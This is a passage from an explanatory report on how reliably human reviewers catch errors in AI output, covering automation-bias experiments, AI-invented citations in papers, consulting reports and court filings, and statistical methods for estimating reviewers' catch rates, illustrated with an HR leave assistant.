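Relying on the sources was sensible because, on questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them thought the sources supported its answer and 66% of the time otherwise. This reliance helped physicians accept good answers, but it also led them to abandon their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, and those 23 cases may have involved harder questions, where physicians were less sure to begin with, so the sources may not fully explain why they changed their answers.

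### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount signs that it is wrong, would explain much of what happened with the drafted messages and the mammograms. People also seem to defer less when they have a reason to doubt a particular suggestion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, those who saw ratings of the AI's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

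People may also miss an error because they don't know enough to recognise it, rather than because of automation bias. One of Beck and colleagues' tables came with a correct figure, but workers needed to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see that it was right. About 79% of them rejected it. People who trusted the AI blindly would have accepted it, so the main problem on that table was a lack of knowledge.

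Suggestions can also stop people from looking for what the AI left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) tested experts marking medical terms in text. Those working without suggestions found a median of 64% of the compound terms, compared with 31% for those with suggestions. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. An officer reading "The limit is five days" could miss the approval rule in the same way, because the answer contains nothing about approval to check against the handbook.

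### The cost of checking

Accepting an answer is almost always quicker than checking it. In the 2021 experiment, experts with a correct suggestion chose a label in about 5 seconds, compared with 7 for those without one. When the suggested label was wrong, they took 5 seconds longer than people without a suggestion. One of the people least likely to accept wrong labels took almost twice the median time, so careful checking may use up the time the AI saves. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

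Beck and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears, because having to type in the correct figure made it more work to report an error but not to find one. The experiment does suggest that an officer who must write a correction for every rejected answer will reject fewer.

More time and money don't reliably make people better at checking AI output. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants had 20 minutes per question and did no better than GPT-4 alone. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the total time workers spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although slower workers caught more errors once the analysis controlled for age, sex and attitudes to AI.

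### Fluent text

Language models write wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones, and many people suspect that this makes the errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would show people the same error in polished and in plain wording.

Fluent prose may lead people to miss more errors, but they also miss errors without it. The radiologists saw only a suggested rating, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' study saw one short sentence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, mentions an older study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses made by software that reads heart traces.

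Evidence on longer explanations is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists did best when GPT-4 gave its reasoning step by step, with its mistakes left in. These results are compatible because, if the advice is usually right, agreeing with it more often will raise people's average accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

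### Rare errors

People may also pay less attention when most of what they read is correct. Biro and colleagues suggest this as a reason physicians missed errors in their study, where 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required giving some physicians more faulty drafts than others.

Beck and colleagues came closest to a test when they made the first three figures all right or all wrong, and found no effect on later judgments. But three correct figures in a row is a short run, and more than half of the figures after that were wrong. Errors were common in all of these experiments compared with what an officer would see from a good assistant:

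| What people checked | Share of AI output that was wrong |
|---|---:|
| Emissions figures (last seven tables) | 57% |
| Diagnostic suggestions in Pakistan (faulty-advice group) | 50% |
| Mammogram ratings (after the first ten) | 30% |
| GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban | 25% |
| Drafted patient messages | 22% |
| Dermatology answers with sources | 12.5% |

If 98% of the leave assistant's answers are right, an officer will meet one wrong answer in every fifty. If attention falls as errors become rarer, the catch rates from these experiments would overestimate how many of those errors the officer catches. None of the experiments shows whether the catch rate would drop, or by how much.

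### When people with AI do better than either alone

People usually give better answers with AI advice, but they are often less accurate than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

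Chanda and colleagues' results show where the advantage goes. Their counts imply this breakdown of the 736 answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians were right 82.6% of the time. They would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer, and 94% if they had always known whether to believe the AI or themselves. They fell short of 94% partly because they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. They lost more by distrusting the AI, failing to reach the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it could have corrected them.

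A person and an AI working together sometimes do better than either would alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that such combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The exceptions were mostly tasks that people already did better than the AI. Combinations also tended to gain on creating content and lose on making decisions. When the review was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no clear average effect.

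In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the people or the chatbot did alone. They thought that questioning the chatbot closely had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They attribute the gain to people answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting what the chatbot told them. This doesn't explain the gain on the experiment's reading comprehension questions.

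Recchia and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 192 people on specialist subjects that few participants knew. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In the 72 conversations where people reached the right answer despite the model's initial mistake, many had noticed contradictions in its answers. This wouldn't help people catch a model whose answers were wrong but consistent.

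The factual results therefore seem to depend on whether people had information that the model lacked. An HR officer who has just heard that the carry-over limit fell to three days can correct an assistant that still uses the old handbook. A temporary worker who has only the assistant's answer and the same old page can't tell that the limit has changed.

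## Errors that passed review in publishing, courts and consulting

In the experiments on reviewers, the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. Nobody knows this about ordinary work, and most errors that get past a reviewer stay hidden. Invented references are easier to count, because anyone can look up a title years later without knowing who wrote or reviewed the document.

### Invented references in scientific papers

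Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three hold preprints, which researchers post before journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published journal articles.

Software searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large databases of publications and matched 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and fixed titles the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest. Only the title had to match, so this test was more lenient than Naser's, which also scored authors and years.

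A reference that fails all these searches may still be real. Even before chatbots, a steady share failed because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2022 and 14 did in 2025, they would estimate that four per 1,000 were invented, but they could not tell which of the 14 those were.

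| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---:|---:|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued through the end of 2025, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references that year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and its figure is scaled up from a tenth of its recent papers.

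Zhao and colleagues consider the total a lower bound. They accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they could have missed invented references that other authors had copied. The main risk of overcounting is that authors may have begun citing more real works that the databases lack, which would add to the excess over the baseline. But papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which suggests that language models are a major cause.

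Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks are likely to miss so few. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

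### What moderators and peer reviewers were checking

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation. Moderation is designed to judge whether a submission is suitable for the site, not to audit its references. Moderators still blocked about a fifth of the invented references, presumably because the manuscripts containing them had other faults. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The 78.8% is therefore the share that passed a general screening, rather than the miss rate of people who were looking up references.

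To test journal review, the researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journals usually ask peer reviewers to judge the methods and whether the results support the conclusions, and leave the accuracy of the reference list to the authors. Authors may have removed the other invented references because a reviewer objected, but they also revise papers for other reasons. The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it can't show how many of the worst papers peer review stopped.

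A journal's influence only roughly predicted its rate of invented references. The rate was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but among the rest it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their practices and received 94 valid responses. Of those who review papers, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly. That matches 23 out of 30 reviewers, so the true share among similar reviewers could plausibly be from 59% to 88%. Authors don't reliably check references either, since 41.5% admitted copying reference entries into their papers without checking them.

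Xu and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a reviewer to verify the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper. Their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security venues, and 16 people needed about a month to check the flags by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

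Looking up references may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications, created only because other papers cite them. A reviewer who searches for such a title will find an entry and may reasonably conclude that the paper exists.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report in October 2025 on how companies were using AI agents and withdrew it in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had disputed the report's claims about them.

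KPMG had a rule that should have prevented these errors. A spokesperson said the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which exposed the errors, found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 resembled a real source but had altered titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

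GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and invented citations, also checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies that cited them. Its item-by-item verdicts give these totals:

| Citation details | Source supported the case study | Partly | No |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate (5 citations) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28 citations) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Checking whether the sources existed would have revealed a problem but not which claims were false. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the text, compared with 11 of the altered ones. One case study said that a Japanese railway company used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The closest source was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

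GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations before publication. The error rate is consistent with that, since 40 of the 45 titles were wrong. Anyone who looked up two at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error. But a checker might have dismissed the wrong titles as careless formatting, and KPMG said it was still investigating. GPTZero also has a product to sell, and it admits that its tool, which flags anything it can't verify online, produces more false alarms than misses. The objections from UBS and the others don't depend on that tool.

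### Court filings

In US courts, the lawyer who files a brief is responsible for its citations. New York lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief with faulty citations in 2025, and a co-defendant's lawyer told him about them on June 22. In an order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge wrote that checking citations is ordinary legal research and that Feldman was not excused "by dint of using emerging technology". The judge also rejected Feldman's claim that he had acknowledged the errors immediately.

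In August the co-defendant's lawyer reported a false citation in a more recent brief. According to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025), Feldman apologised to the judge for a "clerical error". Whatever caused the error, Feldman had been caught once before and still had no check that worked.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm, told a court in 2026 that it had comprehensive policies and training on AI, but that these "were not followed" when it prepared an emergency motion. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in the motion. After a thorough review, Sullivan & Cromwell disclosed errors in earlier submissions as well, which suggests that those errors would have stayed in the record if nobody had challenged the motion.

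In both cases, a lawyer for another party had a strong reason to look for mistakes. When an employee asks the leave assistant about carry-over, no opponent checks the answer.

A lawyer's failure to check a brief can harm the client. In March 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations in a brief in a divorce case. It struck the brief, dismissed the client's appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

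### Government reports

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte in July 2025. Fortune (2025) says the report cited research papers that didn't exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte was responsible for the contents and the department had a chance to check them, but neither corrected the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed them and alerted the media.

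The department said that Deloitte then reviewed the report and "confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect". Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee. Comparing the quotation with the judgment before publication would have exposed the error.

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte Canada report on health care staffing, written for a provincial government, cited invented papers. The report used some of them to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said that correcting the citations would "not impact the report findings". The findings may well be right, but any conclusion supported only by an invented paper is still unsupported after the citation is corrected.

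According to The Next Web, South Africa's government withdrew a national AI policy that cited 67 academic works because AI had invented at least six of them. An official who looked up 20 randomly chosen citations would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six.

### What incident counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. The total had roughly tripled since late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712.

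eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) considers whether better detection might explain the growth, and asks why in that case nobody has found many more cases from earlier years. The question has a simple answer. A case normally enters the database only after a court has written about the problem, and few people recheck citations once a case is over. More AI errors and more careful opponents could both have raised the count.

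Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) normally lists a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, but it makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was only alleged. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 for the whole UK in October by including suspected cases.

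These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Similarly, if the company receives 12 complaints about wrong leave answers in a year, the assistant may have given 500 answers or 50,000, and some employees won't have noticed that their answer was wrong. The court totals also omit errors that reviewers caught before filing, so they can't show how often review works. Zhao and colleagues could estimate what share of errors got past moderation only because they had the rejected manuscripts as well as the accepted ones.

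The caught cases are also a selected sample. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people may make more mistakes than lawyers do, or their opponents may be quicker to check. The types of error are selected too, because it is much easier to prove that a cited case was invented than that a real one doesn't support the argument.

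#### Blaming AI without proof

On December 4, 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations well enough and couldn't explain where they came from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the cases came from, but it removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

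Axis Intelligence's online tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of false citations. The entry cited a real source, summarised it correctly and accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but the source didn't support the category assigned to it.

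The denial also leaves the question open, because it covers only writing the section, and an AI search tool could have supplied the cases beforehand. The lawyer in *Prososki v. Regan* also denied using AI but later admitted it, according to *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026).

Judges often have to infer what caused a defective citation. ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations* reports that a federal judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each after they failed to explain their defective citations "absent the use of generative artificial intelligence or gross carelessness". The fine didn't depend on which was to blame, but a count of AI errors does, because people cited nonexistent sources before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues could subtract an earlier rate of ordinary errors, but the court databases don't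 have one.

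## What a review result can and cannot establish

Someone approved each of those reports and briefs for release, so approval alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose HR officers read 1,000 of the leave assistant's answers before employees see them, and 50 are wrong. If the officers catch a third of the errors, roughly the share the physicians caught in drafted messages, they correct about 17 answers and approve about 33 wrong ones.

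As long as the officers fix every error they catch and add no new ones,

residual error rate = original error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Errors caught, of 50 | Answers still wrong | Residual error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 33% | 17 | 33 | 3.3% |
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.5% |

The number of corrections alone doesn't establish the catch rate, because officers who correct 17 answers may have found 17 of 19 errors or only 17 of 51.

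The arithmetic changes if officers read only the answers that a checker selects. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on detecting mistakes in AI reasoning, gives the error rate among the rest:

error rate among unread answers = original error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of answers selected)

Suppose the checker selects 200 of the 1,000 answers for review, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The other 800 include the remaining 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 2.5%. If the officers catch only a third of the 30 errors they review, they miss another 20, and employees receive 40 wrong answers instead of 50.

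People can also notice an error and fail to fix it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that people correct 80% of those. If people look only at flagged cases, 36% of the detectable errors remain.

### Finding no errors

Suppose an officer checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the wrong answers by luck. If the true rate is p and the officer catches every error in the sample, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1% this is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. The officer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

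For a sample of n answers, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. The rule works well for samples larger than about 30.

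An officer who misses errors needs a weaker limit. Each answer now produces a discovered error with probability p × catch rate, so

upper limit = 3 / (n × catch rate)

For 300 answers and a catch rate of one third, the limit is 3/100, or 3%. The officer would have to check 900 answers without finding an error to bring it back down to 1%.

Finding no errors in a small sample is very weak evidence of accuracy when the catch rate is low. If 5% of answers are wrong, an officer who catches a third of errors has a 43% chance of finding none in 50 answers, compared with 8% for an officer who catches every error.

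Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for the number of animals to test when the test misses some infections. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking both how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they studied.

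If reviewers cannot detect a type of error, checking more answers will not help them find it. An officer who has only the old handbook will approve every ten-day answer, so reading 3,000 of them instead of 300 cannot establish an upper limit on how many are wrong. The food assistance simulation includes errors of this kind, and raising the AI's detection of other errors to 100% does not reveal them.

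### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to mix answers with known errors into an officer's normal work and count how many the officer finds. If the officer finds 10 of 30, the estimate is 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. At 19%, the upper limit on the error rate after the officer finds no errors in 300 answers would be about 5% instead of 3%. Finding 33 of 100 known errors would narrow the range for the catch rate to 25% to 43%.

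Many airports already measure their security staff this way. Software adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

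Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the images were useful for comparing screeners. But results on the images overstated how well screeners did overall. They found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images, which rose to about 90% over four years. Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

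The study also found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison of individuals while the images were still difficult. For decisions that affect a screener personally, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 on average. Twenty planted answers are therefore too few for the company to judge an HR officer.

Planted images can look fake, for example when a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine bags with and without 600 planted threats. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through objects were not. Removing the odd angles would have raised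 the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Visible flaws therefore probably explain little of the gap between results on planted images and results in covert tests. The testers may instead have hidden their items well.

Errors planted in text can also be too easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to show differences between the models, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting information a reader would need. On the final set, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak still doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those authors make.

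The safest errors to plant in the leave assistant's answers are ones it has already made, such as leaving out the manager's approval. These can be taken from the log and adapted to new questions.

A reviewer's catch rate depends on the mix of errors as well as their difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 53% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. Suppose an officer catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of missing conditions. The officer would catch 60% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 42% at work if four out of five real errors are missing conditions and the rest are wrong numbers.

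An officer's ordinary corrections can also reveal a low catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This test is too harsh over a short period, because if 2% of answers are wrong, a batch of 50 still has a 36% chance of containing no errors. It is fair over thousands of answers, where the correction rate also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. An officer who changes 1% of answers when 5% are wrong is catching at most a fifth of the errors.

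### Comparing two reviewers

The company can also estimate the catch rate without planting errors, by having two officers check the same answers separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found.

| | Second officer found it | Second officer missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| First officer found it | 10 | 10 |
| First officer missed it | 5 | Unknown |

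The second officer found 10 of the 20 errors the first officer found, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If that rate also applies to the errors the first officer missed, the 15 errors the second officer found are half of the total, so there are about 30. Together, the officers found 25 different errors, so about five remain undetected.

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived this estimate for misprints in a book. Let M be the total number of errors, and let p and q be the two reviewers' catch rates. The first should find about Mp errors and the second about Mq. If they work independently, both should find about Mpq. Setting these equal to the actual counts A, B and C gives

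total errors ≈ A × B / C

unseen errors ≈ (A − C) × (B − C) / C

With few errors, the estimate is rough. A variant by Chapman adds one to each count, which also makes it usable when the reviewers have no errors in common:

total errors ≈ (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (C + 1) − 1

This gives an estimated total of 29.5 errors in the leave answers, with a 95% margin of about 7, so the number of unseen errors could be from zero to about 11. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48,000 inspections of software documents containing 30 defects each. Chapman's method was the best of the six they tested for deciding whether a document needed another inspection.

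The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the answers contain another 20 errors from the old handbook, and both officers check against that edition. Their counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the formula would still give five unseen errors, but the actual number would be 25. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that such estimates were substantially too low with fewer than four inspectors. The comparison would be more informative if the second officer had a different source or different knowledge.

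False objections, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the first officer also marks five correct answers as wrong, A rises to 25 and the estimated total to 37.5. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, using a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a complete list of links between the proof's files with a text search whose matches were right 81.8% of the time. The two-list formula gave 1.22 times the true number of links. Someone should therefore confirm each reported error before the company uses the formula.

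### When reviewers disagree

Confirming errors is harder than it sounds, because careful people often disagree about what counts as one. Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (March 2026) describes tests of an AI marketing assistant before release. Two people independently judged 60 of its responses without seeing the automated verdicts. They agreed on 83.3%, but their kappa was only 0.359, because most of that agreement could have come from both accepting most responses. The published figures imply these counts:

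| | Second person accepted | Second person rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First person accepted | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| First person rejected | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Of the 14 responses that at least one person rejected, both rejected only four. If the first person's verdicts are the gold labels, the second has a catch rate of 4 out of 12, or 33%. If the second person's verdicts are the gold labels, the first has a catch rate of 4 out of 6, or 67%.

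If every rejection was right, the two-reviewer formula gives 12 × 6 / 4, or 18 bad responses. If only the shared rejections were right, the two reviewers found four bad responses between them. The formula can't show which rejections were right, so someone has to go through the ten disagreements and decide.

Reviewers often agree on the facts but apply different standards. One HR officer might reject "The limit is five days" because it omits the manager's approval, while another accepts it because the limit is correct. A third officer can break the tie on that answer, but the same disagreement will recur until the company decides whether an omitted condition counts as an error.

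### Errors in gold labels

Gold labels can be wrong even when nobody disagrees with them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether language models could appraise papers on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, a catch rate of 25% against the evaluator's list, but it also found three errors that the evaluator had missed. GPT-5 and the evaluator therefore each found four of the seven errors identified in total.

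Wrong labels distort the measured catch rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers about leave are wrong, and the people writing the gold labels make a mistake on 2% of the answers. They will mark nearly all of the 20 as wrong, but also about 20 of the 980 correct answers. About half the answers they mark as wrong are then correct, so an officer who judged all 1,000 perfectly would appear to catch only about 50% of the errors.

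The labels are therefore worth rechecking wherever an officer or a checker disagrees with them. Rechecking only those cases tends to make the officer look better, because any error that the officer and the labels share stays hidden. Rechecking a random sample of the cases where the officer and the labels agree would find some of these shared errors.

### What the supplied material can't show

Reviewers can judge only what they are shown. In Maiorano's study, the automated test had failed 20 of the 60 responses, 16 for taking more than 15 seconds and four for technical faults in how the system handled the request. The agreement figures imply that one reviewer accepted 14 of those 20 and the other accepted 18. That doesn't make either of them careless, since the text of a response doesn't show how long it took to arrive.

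An HR officer who has only the assistant's answer and the passages it retrieved is in a similar position on four questions.

| Question | Why the officer can't tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source true? | The old handbook fully supports the ten-day answer | The rule currently in force |
| Did the search miss a relevant document? | The officer sees only what the search found | A separate search of the whole collection |
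| Did the model use the source? | An answer from memory can match the page | A rerun with altered figures |
| Are unreviewed answers from another period as good? | The sample contains none of them | A new random sample |

A missed document is especially hard to notice because the answer can still look correct. Suppose a separate policy lets employees returning from parental leave carry over eight days, but the search didn't find it. When one of these employees asks about carry-over, the assistant answers five days, citing the ordinary rule. The answer matches the cited passage word for word but is wrong for this employee. If an officer searches the collection again and finds no such policy, that shows only that two searches failed to find one.

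Results from one period may not apply to another, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose it gets 10% of carry-over questions wrong and 2% of all others. In June, when carry-over makes up 5% of questions, its overall error rate is 2.4%. In December, when carry-over makes up 40%, the rate is 5.2%. A random sample from June would give the wrong figure for December, however large it was and however well the officers reviewed it. A new model or handbook could also change the 10% and 2% error rates.

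Within one period, the error rate among unreviewed answers is an estimate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes people reviewing a model's classification of patients' treatments, starting with the cases the system selected. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could compare the true residual error with the estimates. The true error typically fell to 5% once people had reviewed 42% of the patients. An estimate calibrated on the completed reviews reached 5% after 56% had been reviewed, and one based on the model's stated confidence reached it after 84%. A team that aimed for 5% and relied on the model's confidence would have reviewed about twice as many patients as necessary, and with an overconfident model it could have stopped too early.

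### What review can establish

Finding an error is much stronger evidence than finding none. If an officer shows that the handbook requires a manager's approval and the assistant told an employee that it doesn't, the answer is wrong, however many errors the officer usually misses. A few errors like this can justify withdrawing an assistant, but launching one requires more evidence than a few answers in which reviewers found no errors.

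Review also works well when the question is narrow and the evidence is on the page. An officer can establish that a quotation matches the January 2026 handbook exactly, that the answer gives the same number of days as the rule, or that the dates add up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts that sometimes contained a wrong financial figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Every error it missed was on a line it hadn't looked up.

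Software can do exact comparisons more reliably than people. Some of the online workers missed incorrect emissions figures even with the correct ones on the screen. Leaving these comparisons to software gives the officer more time for questions that need judgment, such as whether a rule applies to the employee who asked.

Expertise matters most on those questions, because an expert knows things that the supplied material leaves out. An officer who has handled leave for years may remember that parental leave has its own carry-over rule and look for it.

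An expert can still be misled, as the experienced radiologists were, or be out of date. An officer who remembers last year's limit may change a correct answer to a wrong one. It is safer for the officer to treat that memory as a reason to look up the current rule, and to record the document that confirmed it.

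## Designing review so that more errors are caught

Officers can't read every answer carefully, so the company has to decide which ones they read. Suppose the leave assistant has given 10,000 answers, of which 400 are ungrounded. A checker flags 90% of the ungrounded answers and 30% of the grounded ones.

| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 360 | 2,880 | 3,240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 6,720 | 6,760 |
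| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

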